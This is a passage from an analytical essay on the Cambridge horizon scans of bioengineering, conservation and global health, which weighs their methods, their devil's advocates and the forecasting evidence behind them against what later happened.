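Nine of the first-round top 20 issues were also in the second-round top 20, about as many as chance would produce. Picking 20 of the 41 shortlisted issues at random would include about 10 of them on average (20 × 20/41). Within the shortlist, then, being in the top 20 before the workshop gave an issue no advantage after it.

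Noise can explain some of this. The first cut had removed the low-scoring issues, so those left had fairly similar averages, and 13 of the original participants missed the second round. But the other 25 were scoring the same issues again, and if they had mostly kept their opinions, more of the early favourites should have survived. The workshop and the cynics' research probably changed many people's minds.

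It is unclear whether discussion improved the participants' judgements. A cynic might have taught the group something by finding that a technology was further along than its summary suggested, but a confident speaker might also have swayed them. Private scoring protects people from pressure to conform, but it doesn't stop 25 people from being persuaded by the same weak argument. Having two separate groups discuss the same shortlist could help distinguish these explanations. If both groups promoted the same issues, the evidence would be a more likely reason than who happened to speak. Neither bioengineering scan included such a test.

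The reshuffling also casts doubt on the first cut. If early rank mattered so little among the top 41, some issues just below the cutoff might also have done well after discussion. The conservation scans and the 2017 scan let participants rescue issues at this stage, but Kemp and colleagues describe no such step.

The workshop did almost nothing to favour novelty. On average, 69 per cent of participants had already heard of each issue on the final list, compared with 71 per cent for the shortlist. The published percentages fit 34 score sheets (73.53 per cent is 25 out of 34), so about 23 people knew the typical final issue and 11 did not.

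This matters less than it might because the participants were specialists, and the list was also meant for policy-makers and the public, who would have recognised fewer of the issues. A yes-or-no question is also a crude measure, since someone may have heard of gene drives without considering what a pesticide company might do with one. Still, an issue that two-thirds of a varied panel know is hardly an early signal. The list is better described as a selection of developments that specialists knew about and thought others should know about too.

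### Did the devil's advocates help?

Kemp and colleagues introduced devil's advocates because most forecasting methods are poor at identifying unlikely events with severe consequences. They secretly asked two participants to propose more speculative and transformative issues, and two others to argue against the dominant view at the workshop.

The first pair proposed nine issues, of which six reached the shortlist and four the final list. Kemp and colleagues call this "disproportionately successful", because 20 final issues among 38 participants is about one for every two people. But the pair also proposed more issues than most, at 4.5 each, compared with about 2.2 per participant on the long list, which merging had shortened.

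It is fairer to compare issues with issues. Twenty of the 83 on the long list, or 24 per cent, reached the final list, so nine typical issues would produce about 2.2 successes. For nine issues drawn at random, the chance of four or more successes is one minus the chances of zero, one, two and three:

1 − 0.072 − 0.236 − 0.320 − 0.236 ≈ 0.14

A result this good would therefore happen by chance about one time in seven. Six or more of the nine would make the shortlist by chance a little less than one time in four. The devil's advocates may have had a real advantage, but nine issues are too few to show it.

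Their issues were also not much more novel. On average, 68 per cent of participants had heard of them, compared with 70 per cent for issues overall. Kemp and colleagues point out that the figure falls to 61 per cent without the two best-known issues, and call the remainder "significantly more novel", but they report no statistical test. Dropping the two best-known issues from any small group would make the rest look more novel. Kemp and colleagues also give no evidence of the effect of the two critics at the workshop, which would be harder to measure.

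The main reasons to use devil's advocates are that they require almost no resources and address a real weakness. CSER now recommends them in its guide to horizon scanning as a remedy for groupthink.

### The British and World Health Organization exercises

Three months before the bioengineering workshop, Kemp, Sutherland and others held a different kind of exercise in Cambridge, to find the most important research questions for protecting Britain from disease, invasive species and biological misuse. *80 questions for UK biological security* (Kemp, Aldridge and colleagues, 2021) describes the exercise. The organisers invited 59 experts, and 41 agreed to take part, including staff from five government agencies and a parliamentarian. The participants consulted another 168 people and produced 450 questions. Each question had to have a factual answer that research could realistically find.

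Thirty-two participants voted for the top tenth of the questions in any area they knew well. At a one-day workshop on 17 July 2019, 35 participants sorted the questions into gold, silver and bronze. They chose 80 gold questions in the group sessions, then swapped 11 of them for others in the final session. One of the final questions is whether the wide availability of made-to-order DNA threatens Britain, and how to reduce any such threat.

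CSER lists this exercise among its horizon scans, but the exercise was meant to set research priorities, and novelty was not a criterion. *Trouble on the horizon* treats surveys of priority issues as separate from horizon scanning. The format has some advantages for policy over the bioengineering scans. Civil servants helped to choose the questions, and a research funder can act on a well-posed question more easily than on a half-page description of a trend.

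Kemp then worked on two scans for the World Health Organization (WHO), each producing 15 priorities for the next two decades. The first, which WHO published in 2021, covered dual-use research of concern. CSER gives the laboratory synthesis of horsepox virus as a recent example of such research. The European Virus Archive (2024) cites the scan's list in its guidelines on dual-use research.

The second scan dealt with global health more broadly. According to WHO's *Emerging trends and technologies* (2022), 29 experts proposed 68 issues, and the organisers merged some to leave 58. The experts scored these from 1 to 100, and the organisers kept 27. Because of the pandemic, the discussion took place on an online forum in February 2021, with two live two-hour sessions. Only 16 experts took part in this stage and the second round of scoring.

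The 15 priorities include vaccine distribution, telemedicine and misinformation, none of which was obscure in 2021. WHO acknowledges "a systematic bias against novel issues", since every issue on the shortlist was one that at least 60 per cent of the experts had heard of, and attributes it to a general weakness of Delphi-like methods. A simpler cause may have been the scoring instructions. Experts gave each issue a score reflecting its impact and plausibility, and reported separately whether they had heard of it, so novelty had no formal weight in the score. The report also doesn't mention any devil's advocates.

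Engineered phage therapy appears on both this list and the 2020 bioengineering list. The overlap is weak corroboration because at least three of the 16 experts had also taken part in the 2020 scan, and the organisers had given everyone a summary of its findings.

Kemp and colleagues intended to repeat the bioengineering scan every three years, which would have meant new editions in about 2023 and 2026, but no later edition seems to have appeared. CSER's list of its scans includes no later one on bioengineering, and searches of the web and PubMed, a database of medical research, find none. In 2024 CSER reprinted Kemp and colleagues' paper in an anthology.

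### Automated searching

A manual scan takes months and relies on busy people volunteering their time. Computers could reduce this work and make the search more systematic, and CSER has tried this for its own subject. In its "living bibliography", The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA), people judge whether papers are relevant to existential risk, and a machine-learning model trained on their judgements identifies newer papers that are likely to be relevant. This is useful for keeping up with a known field, but the model may miss a paper on an unrecognised danger if it doesn't resemble the papers already judged relevant.

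Wintle and colleagues describe other limits of automated searches. News of an event may take time to appear online, and much useful material is unpublished, confidential or behind a paywall. Keyword searches require some idea of what to look for. People must also check the results, which can be a lot of work when the search covers many topics. Human scanners can learn of unpublished work from colleagues and at conferences.

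Some newer methods search text for signs that an idea is emerging. Excited language may mark a new idea, while growing use of abbreviations suggests that specialists have begun to treat it as established. *Horizon Scanning in Tissue Engineering Using Citation Network Analysis* (2023) instead uses citations between papers. It presents this as an alternative to expert opinion, which it criticises as subjective and unable to keep up with the volume of research. However, citations take time to accumulate, so this approach is better at finding a growing field than the first paper in one.

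Wintle and colleagues called progress towards using AI to detect issues "slow" and thought that computers might never outperform humans at understanding natural language. Their chapter appeared in CSER's 2024 anthology, but its references suggest they wrote it around 2019 or 2020. Advances in language models have since made that view outdated. A model can now search by meaning instead of keyword, read papers in many languages and summarise far more of them than a panel could.

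These abilities deal with the problems of keywords and volume, but not with the lack of access to unpublished work. Like human scanners, models might favour familiar issues, because their training text contains far more about well-known subjects than obscure ones. A language model might be more useful for the cynic's job of checking whether a supposedly new issue has a long history than for suggesting issues.

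People still do the scanning in the Cambridge conservation series, but the two AI-assisted submissions to the 2026 edition show that participants can bring language models into a scan without the organisers planning for it. The method depends on independent judgements, and if several participants ask the same model for ideas, their submissions may look independent when they are not. There is no standard rule for disclosing the use of a model. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies*, published in April 2026, notes that the field still lacks standard guidance even for reporting how scanners identify, select and prioritise health technologies.

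## Whether the scans found what later mattered

A scan can identify an issue early but be wrong about when it will matter, and even a scan that is right about both may not lead anyone to act. The evidence on the Cambridge scans is strongest on whether they identified issues early, and most of it comes from the people who ran them.

### The ten-year review

Only one Cambridge scan, the first global conservation scan of 2009, seems to have had a formal review. In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) assessed how far each of its 15 issues had developed. They wrote a short review of each issue, counted the scientific papers and news articles that mentioned it before and after the scan, and used Delphi-style scoring to judge how much its importance had changed. They concluded that five issues had become widely important, six had developed moderately, one had had little effect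 and three had not emerged. The five include microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile devices to collect environmental data.

Conservation organisations also answered a survey in 2010 and again in 2018. According to Wintle and colleagues, 77 per cent had not heard of microplastics as an issue in 2010, 54 per cent had not heard of synthetic meat, and 31 per cent had not heard of the use of mobile sensing. Both papers report 12 organisations, but 12 answers cannot produce a figure of 77 per cent. All three figures fit 13 answers (10, 7 and 4), so one more organisation probably responded than reported. By 2018 awareness of every issue had risen, and the organisations' involvement had grown most for microplastics and mobile sensing.

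The microplastics figure is the best evidence that a Cambridge scan identified an issue early. Ten of 13 organisations that work on conservation full-time did not know of the issue, whereas 69 per cent of participants in the 2020 bioengineering scan already knew the typical issue on their final list. The marine biologist Richard Thompson and his colleagues had already described microplastics in *Science* in 2004, so the scanners picked up something that a few specialists knew but most of the profession did not. Kemp and colleagues, citing an earlier paper by Sutherland's group, write that the conservation scans identified microplastics, cultivated meat and gene editing of invasive species about six years before the public took notice.

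It is harder to say whether 11 issues out of 15 with at least moderate effects is a good result. Sutherland and colleagues were assessing their own list and had nothing to compare it with. The result is impressive if few of the issues that the scanners rejected in 2009 also grew in importance, but if most of them did, the scoring and the workshop added little. The article counts need a similar comparison, because the total number of scientific papers rises every year. No one has counted the important developments that the scan missed, a gap that Wintle and colleagues acknowledge.

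The 2020 bioengineering scan would be easier to test, because Kemp and colleagues published their long list and its scores. An outside group could judge how far each of the 83 issues has developed without knowing which 20 the participants chose, then compare the chosen issues with the rest. No independent evaluation of any Cambridge scan seems to have appeared between 2020 and 2026. Such checks are easier in health care, where a promising device may later go through a formal assessment. Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues (2025), in *RedETS Horizon Scanning*, used such assessments to study the accuracy of a Spanish scanning programme from 2016 to 2023.

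### Tests of Delphi and IDEA

Lacking direct tests of the scans, Kemp and colleagues cite evidence on related methods. They write that structured approaches such as Delphi and IDEA "outperform other forecasting methods, such as prediction markets". In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price is used to estimate the event's probability.

Their source, *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017), is more cautious. It reports that IDEA "performed well relative to" a prediction market and a simple average of forecasts on geopolitical questions. But some of the results were not statistically significant, and Hanea and colleagues warned that the study might have been too small to detect important effects. Well-designed polls of forecasters also beat a prediction market in the same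 tournament, so beating one was a modest achievement in this setting.

*The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, by Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, describes data collected over four years from 150 people, who worked in groups of about ten and each answered at least one of 155 questions. Most of the questions resolved within 12 months. A typical one was whether the Turkish government would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before 1 April 2013. Participants followed the usual IDEA steps and held their discussions online.

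The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question with forecast probability p, it is

Brier score = 2 × (p − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 2. Someone who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores 0.08 if it happens and 1.28 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.5 every time.

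Most participants' average scores improved after discussion. The study had no control group that answered twice without discussion, so answering a second time might have helped by itself. People who commented more and shared more material also had better scores, although this may be because diligent people forecast better. Another analysis of geopolitical forecasts, *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement*, found that discussion made participants' judgements only modestly less independent, and that gains in group accuracy made up for this.

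Participants also became more confident after discussion, but the researchers found no reliable link between their confidence and their accuracy. That finding partly supports Kemp and colleagues' decision not to ask scanners how uncertain they were.

Laboratory evidence for Delphi is weaker. In *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets*, Graefe had 227 people estimate percentages for ten factual questions and found no significant overall difference between the four methods. Delphi groups beat ordinary meetings on two questions and matched them on the other eight. Unlike a horizon scan, however, the task did not depend on different people knowing different things.

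For longer periods, Kemp and colleagues cite a review of an old Delphi exercise on health care, whose results were accurate for 14 of 18 issues (78 per cent). That figure means little unless we know how easy the predictions were. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* includes this review among several that share many problems. Old forecasts are often vague, rarely come with probabilities and usually lack a simple baseline for comparison.

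Finley and Parente's related study, *A 30-year retrospective case analysis in the Delphi of cognitive rehabilitation therapy* (2019), has similar problems. It returned to 31 scenarios that Parente had put to 50 professionals in 1987. About 80 per cent of the predictions about whether something would happen were correct, with a significant bias towards predicting things that did not happen. If 25 of the 31 scenarios had come true, a person who answered "yes" to everything would have scored 81 per cent. Parente was checking his own exercise, as Sutherland was.

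The findings of other retrospectives vary with the exercise and with who judges it. Kreling, in *Should we trust the oracle?*, went back to the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast, found their predictions over-optimistic and reported that many had become disillusioned with the project. RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) rates a 1964 exercise with 82 experts more favourably, crediting it with successes such as artificial organs. Much depends on how generously a judge reads the wording. For example, Open Philanthropy quotes a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but the forecast did not define "reliable".

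Harold Sackman's objections to Delphi were broader. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), written for RAND itself, he called the conventional technique unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and urged forecasters to replace it with properly tested questionnaires and experiments. Kemp and colleagues cite a 1975 version of his critique in their list of limitations. They answer that expert judgement is warranted where data are missing, and that existing evaluations of structured methods are promising.

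The tournament results weaken Sackman's case because they are the kind of test he found missing. But he allowed that, even without such tests, Delphi had one possible use as an informal aid to thinking. CSER comes close to this when it presents scanning as a way to explore possible futures. If exploration is the scans' only purpose, they don't need a record of accurate prediction, but getting 14 of 18 issues right doesn't count in their favour either.

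Accuracy on checkable questions probably carries over to only part of a scan. Whether a laboratory method works yet is a factual matter, and a group can correct an error about it in discussion. But scanners also have to come up with the issues themselves, whereas the US intelligence agency wrote the tournament questions, and a gap in the scanners' list may go unnoticed. They also look up to 20 years ahead. Hanea and colleagues leave open whether discussion works as well when people seek status or guard information, which could matter in a scan because participants may propose issues from the fields they work in.

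### What became of the bioengineering issues

Predicting when an issue will matter may take different skills from identifying it. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Several of the bioengineering issues fit this pattern.

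| Issue | Scan and time band | Later events |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome editing | 2017, under 5 years | He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls from edited embryos in November 2018 |
| Platform technologies for pandemics | 2017, over 10 years | Britain authorised a messenger-RNA vaccine against COVID-19 in December 2020 |
| Protein design by function | 2020, under 5 years | DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2 in late 2020; David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computational protein design |
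| Replacement organs from pigs | 2020, over 10 years | Surgeons in Maryland transplanted a pig heart into a living patient in January 2022 |

The 2017 scan's warning about genome editing was well timed, appearing about a year before He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies. (Kemp and colleagues date the announcement to late 2019, which is when a Chinese court sentenced him to prison.) But the issue was already well known, as scientists had been debating heritable editing in public since at least 2015. Wintle and colleagues urged policy-makers to make sure that such work followed agreed ethical guidelines, and He Jiankui went ahead without them. A journal article could hardly have stopped him, but the case shows that even a correct and well-timed warning may change little.

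Platform vaccines were a better choice of issue, but the 2017 scan dated them less accurately, placing them in a distant time band. The bands were meant to reflect how soon an issue could affect risks to society, and platform vaccines did so in about three years. By May 2020 Kemp and colleagues could report that many COVID-19 vaccine candidates came from reusable platforms built for influenza, SARS or Ebola. The relevance of an emergency technology depends on when the emergency comes. Nobody could have predicted the date of the pandemic, which is a reason not to put such a technology in a distant band.

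Protein design is probably the scans' best result. Kemp and colleagues wrote of "a potential revolution" driven partly by machine learning, and AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's structure from its sequence, appeared about six months later. Researchers have since used generative AI to design proteins that bind to chosen targets. The signs were already strong in 2020, since the scan cites 2019 work that used machine learning to predict protein structures. The scan also warned about misuse, and in 2024 more than 90 protein designers signed voluntary commitments on the responsible use of AI in their field, though there is no sign that the scan prompted these commitments.

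Whether the scan was right about pig organs depends on what "most relevant" means. David Bennett, the first living person to receive a gene-edited pig heart, had the transplant less than two years after the scan and survived for about two months. Surgeons transplanted pig kidneys into living patients in 2024, and US regulators cleared formal trials in 2025. The scan's time band was badly wrong if it referred to first use in patients, but it may still prove right if it referred to routine treatment, because the problems the scan listed, immune rejection and the unknown lifespan of the organs, remain.

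These issues all had conspicuous later news, so they can't provide a success rate. Kemp and colleagues' own update on the 2017 list has the same limitation, because it covers four of the 20 issues and all four had continued to develop. Besides genome editing and vaccine platforms, they mention continued military funding and a field study in which engineered photosynthesis increased plant growth by about 20 per cent. By late 2026, only the ten issues in the two lists' under-five-year bands had reached the end of their time band.

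Mirror life is a more troubling case because the scanners left it out. Thirty-eight scientists warned in *Science* in December 2024 that bacteria built from mirror-image molecules might evade the defences of people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody create such organisms unless strong new evidence showed them to be safe. The 2017 scanners had set aside xenobiology, the broader field that includes mirror organisms, as too improbable, difficult or remote. The closest issue on their final list was codon reassignment, which they presented as a safety feature.

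The scanners may have been right about how difficult it is to make a mirror cell. Nobody has made one, and the scientists who issued the warning thought it was at least a decade away. But a decade from 2024 is within the 20 years that participants in the 2017 scan were asked to consider, and the potential harm is far greater than for most of the issues they kept. They had already considered xenobiology, so they needed a way to keep a remote but very severe possibility under review rather than a better way to search. The conservation scan for 2026 did include mirror life, but it came out a year after the warning in *Science*.

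### Who acted on the scans

The Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), which funds environmental science in Britain, is the conservation scans' best-documented user. Wintle and colleagues report that the scans helped inform its "Forward Look" strategic planning. NERC also funded the scans, so it had a reason to read them. Sutherland and Ockendon repeat an unattributed remark that the scans might be the most effective funding NERC has ever provided.

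An exercise on Antarctic science had a clearer effect. Seventy-five representatives of the research community cut about 1,000 submitted questions to 80 at a workshop. A follow-up project then brought scientists together with research funders and the organisations that run Antarctic logistics. Sixty experts considered which technologies the research would need, how long they would take to develop and what they would cost. According to Wintle and colleagues, national Antarctic programmes have used the results to set goals and guide investment. Mahlo Kennicutt, one of the chapter's three authors, was also lead author of the Antarctic papers, so the account again comes from someone involved in the exercise. Still, it gives a plausible reason for the uptake, which is that the funders and logistics organisations had helped to write the plan.

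The bioengineering scans had no such follow-up. The organisers of WHO's later scan of global health gave participants a summary of the 2020 findings, but this was use by another scan rather than by a government. Any influence on governments would be hard to trace, because officials combine advice from many sources without recording where each idea came from, and policies may take years to change. If a government later regulates something on the list, it may have acted for unrelated reasons. Wintle and colleagues add that academics who produce a scan unasked are more likely to be ignored, because it may be unclear who is responsible for using it.

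Even a willing government may be badly organised to respond to early signals, which almost by definition have little evidence behind them. *Anticipatory governance for newcomers* describes British horizon scanning as fragmented, with departments working in silos, and argues that relying heavily on robust evidence makes it harder to deal with unknown dangers.

Researchers do not always follow a published list of priorities. Jucker, Wintle and colleagues (2018) revisited a list that Sutherland and others had compiled in 2008 in *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*. They used a questionnaire to judge each question's relevance and counted review articles to estimate how much it had been studied. After a decade, some highly relevant questions had received few reviews, especially those on fresh water, the role of social structures and the effects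 of conservation projects.

In its later work, CSER treats scanning as one part of a wider effort. In *Foreseeing Extreme Technological Risk*, a chapter in a book named after the programme, Kemp (2024) covers horizon scans alongside the TERRA bibliography and proposes "a systems approach" as the next step.
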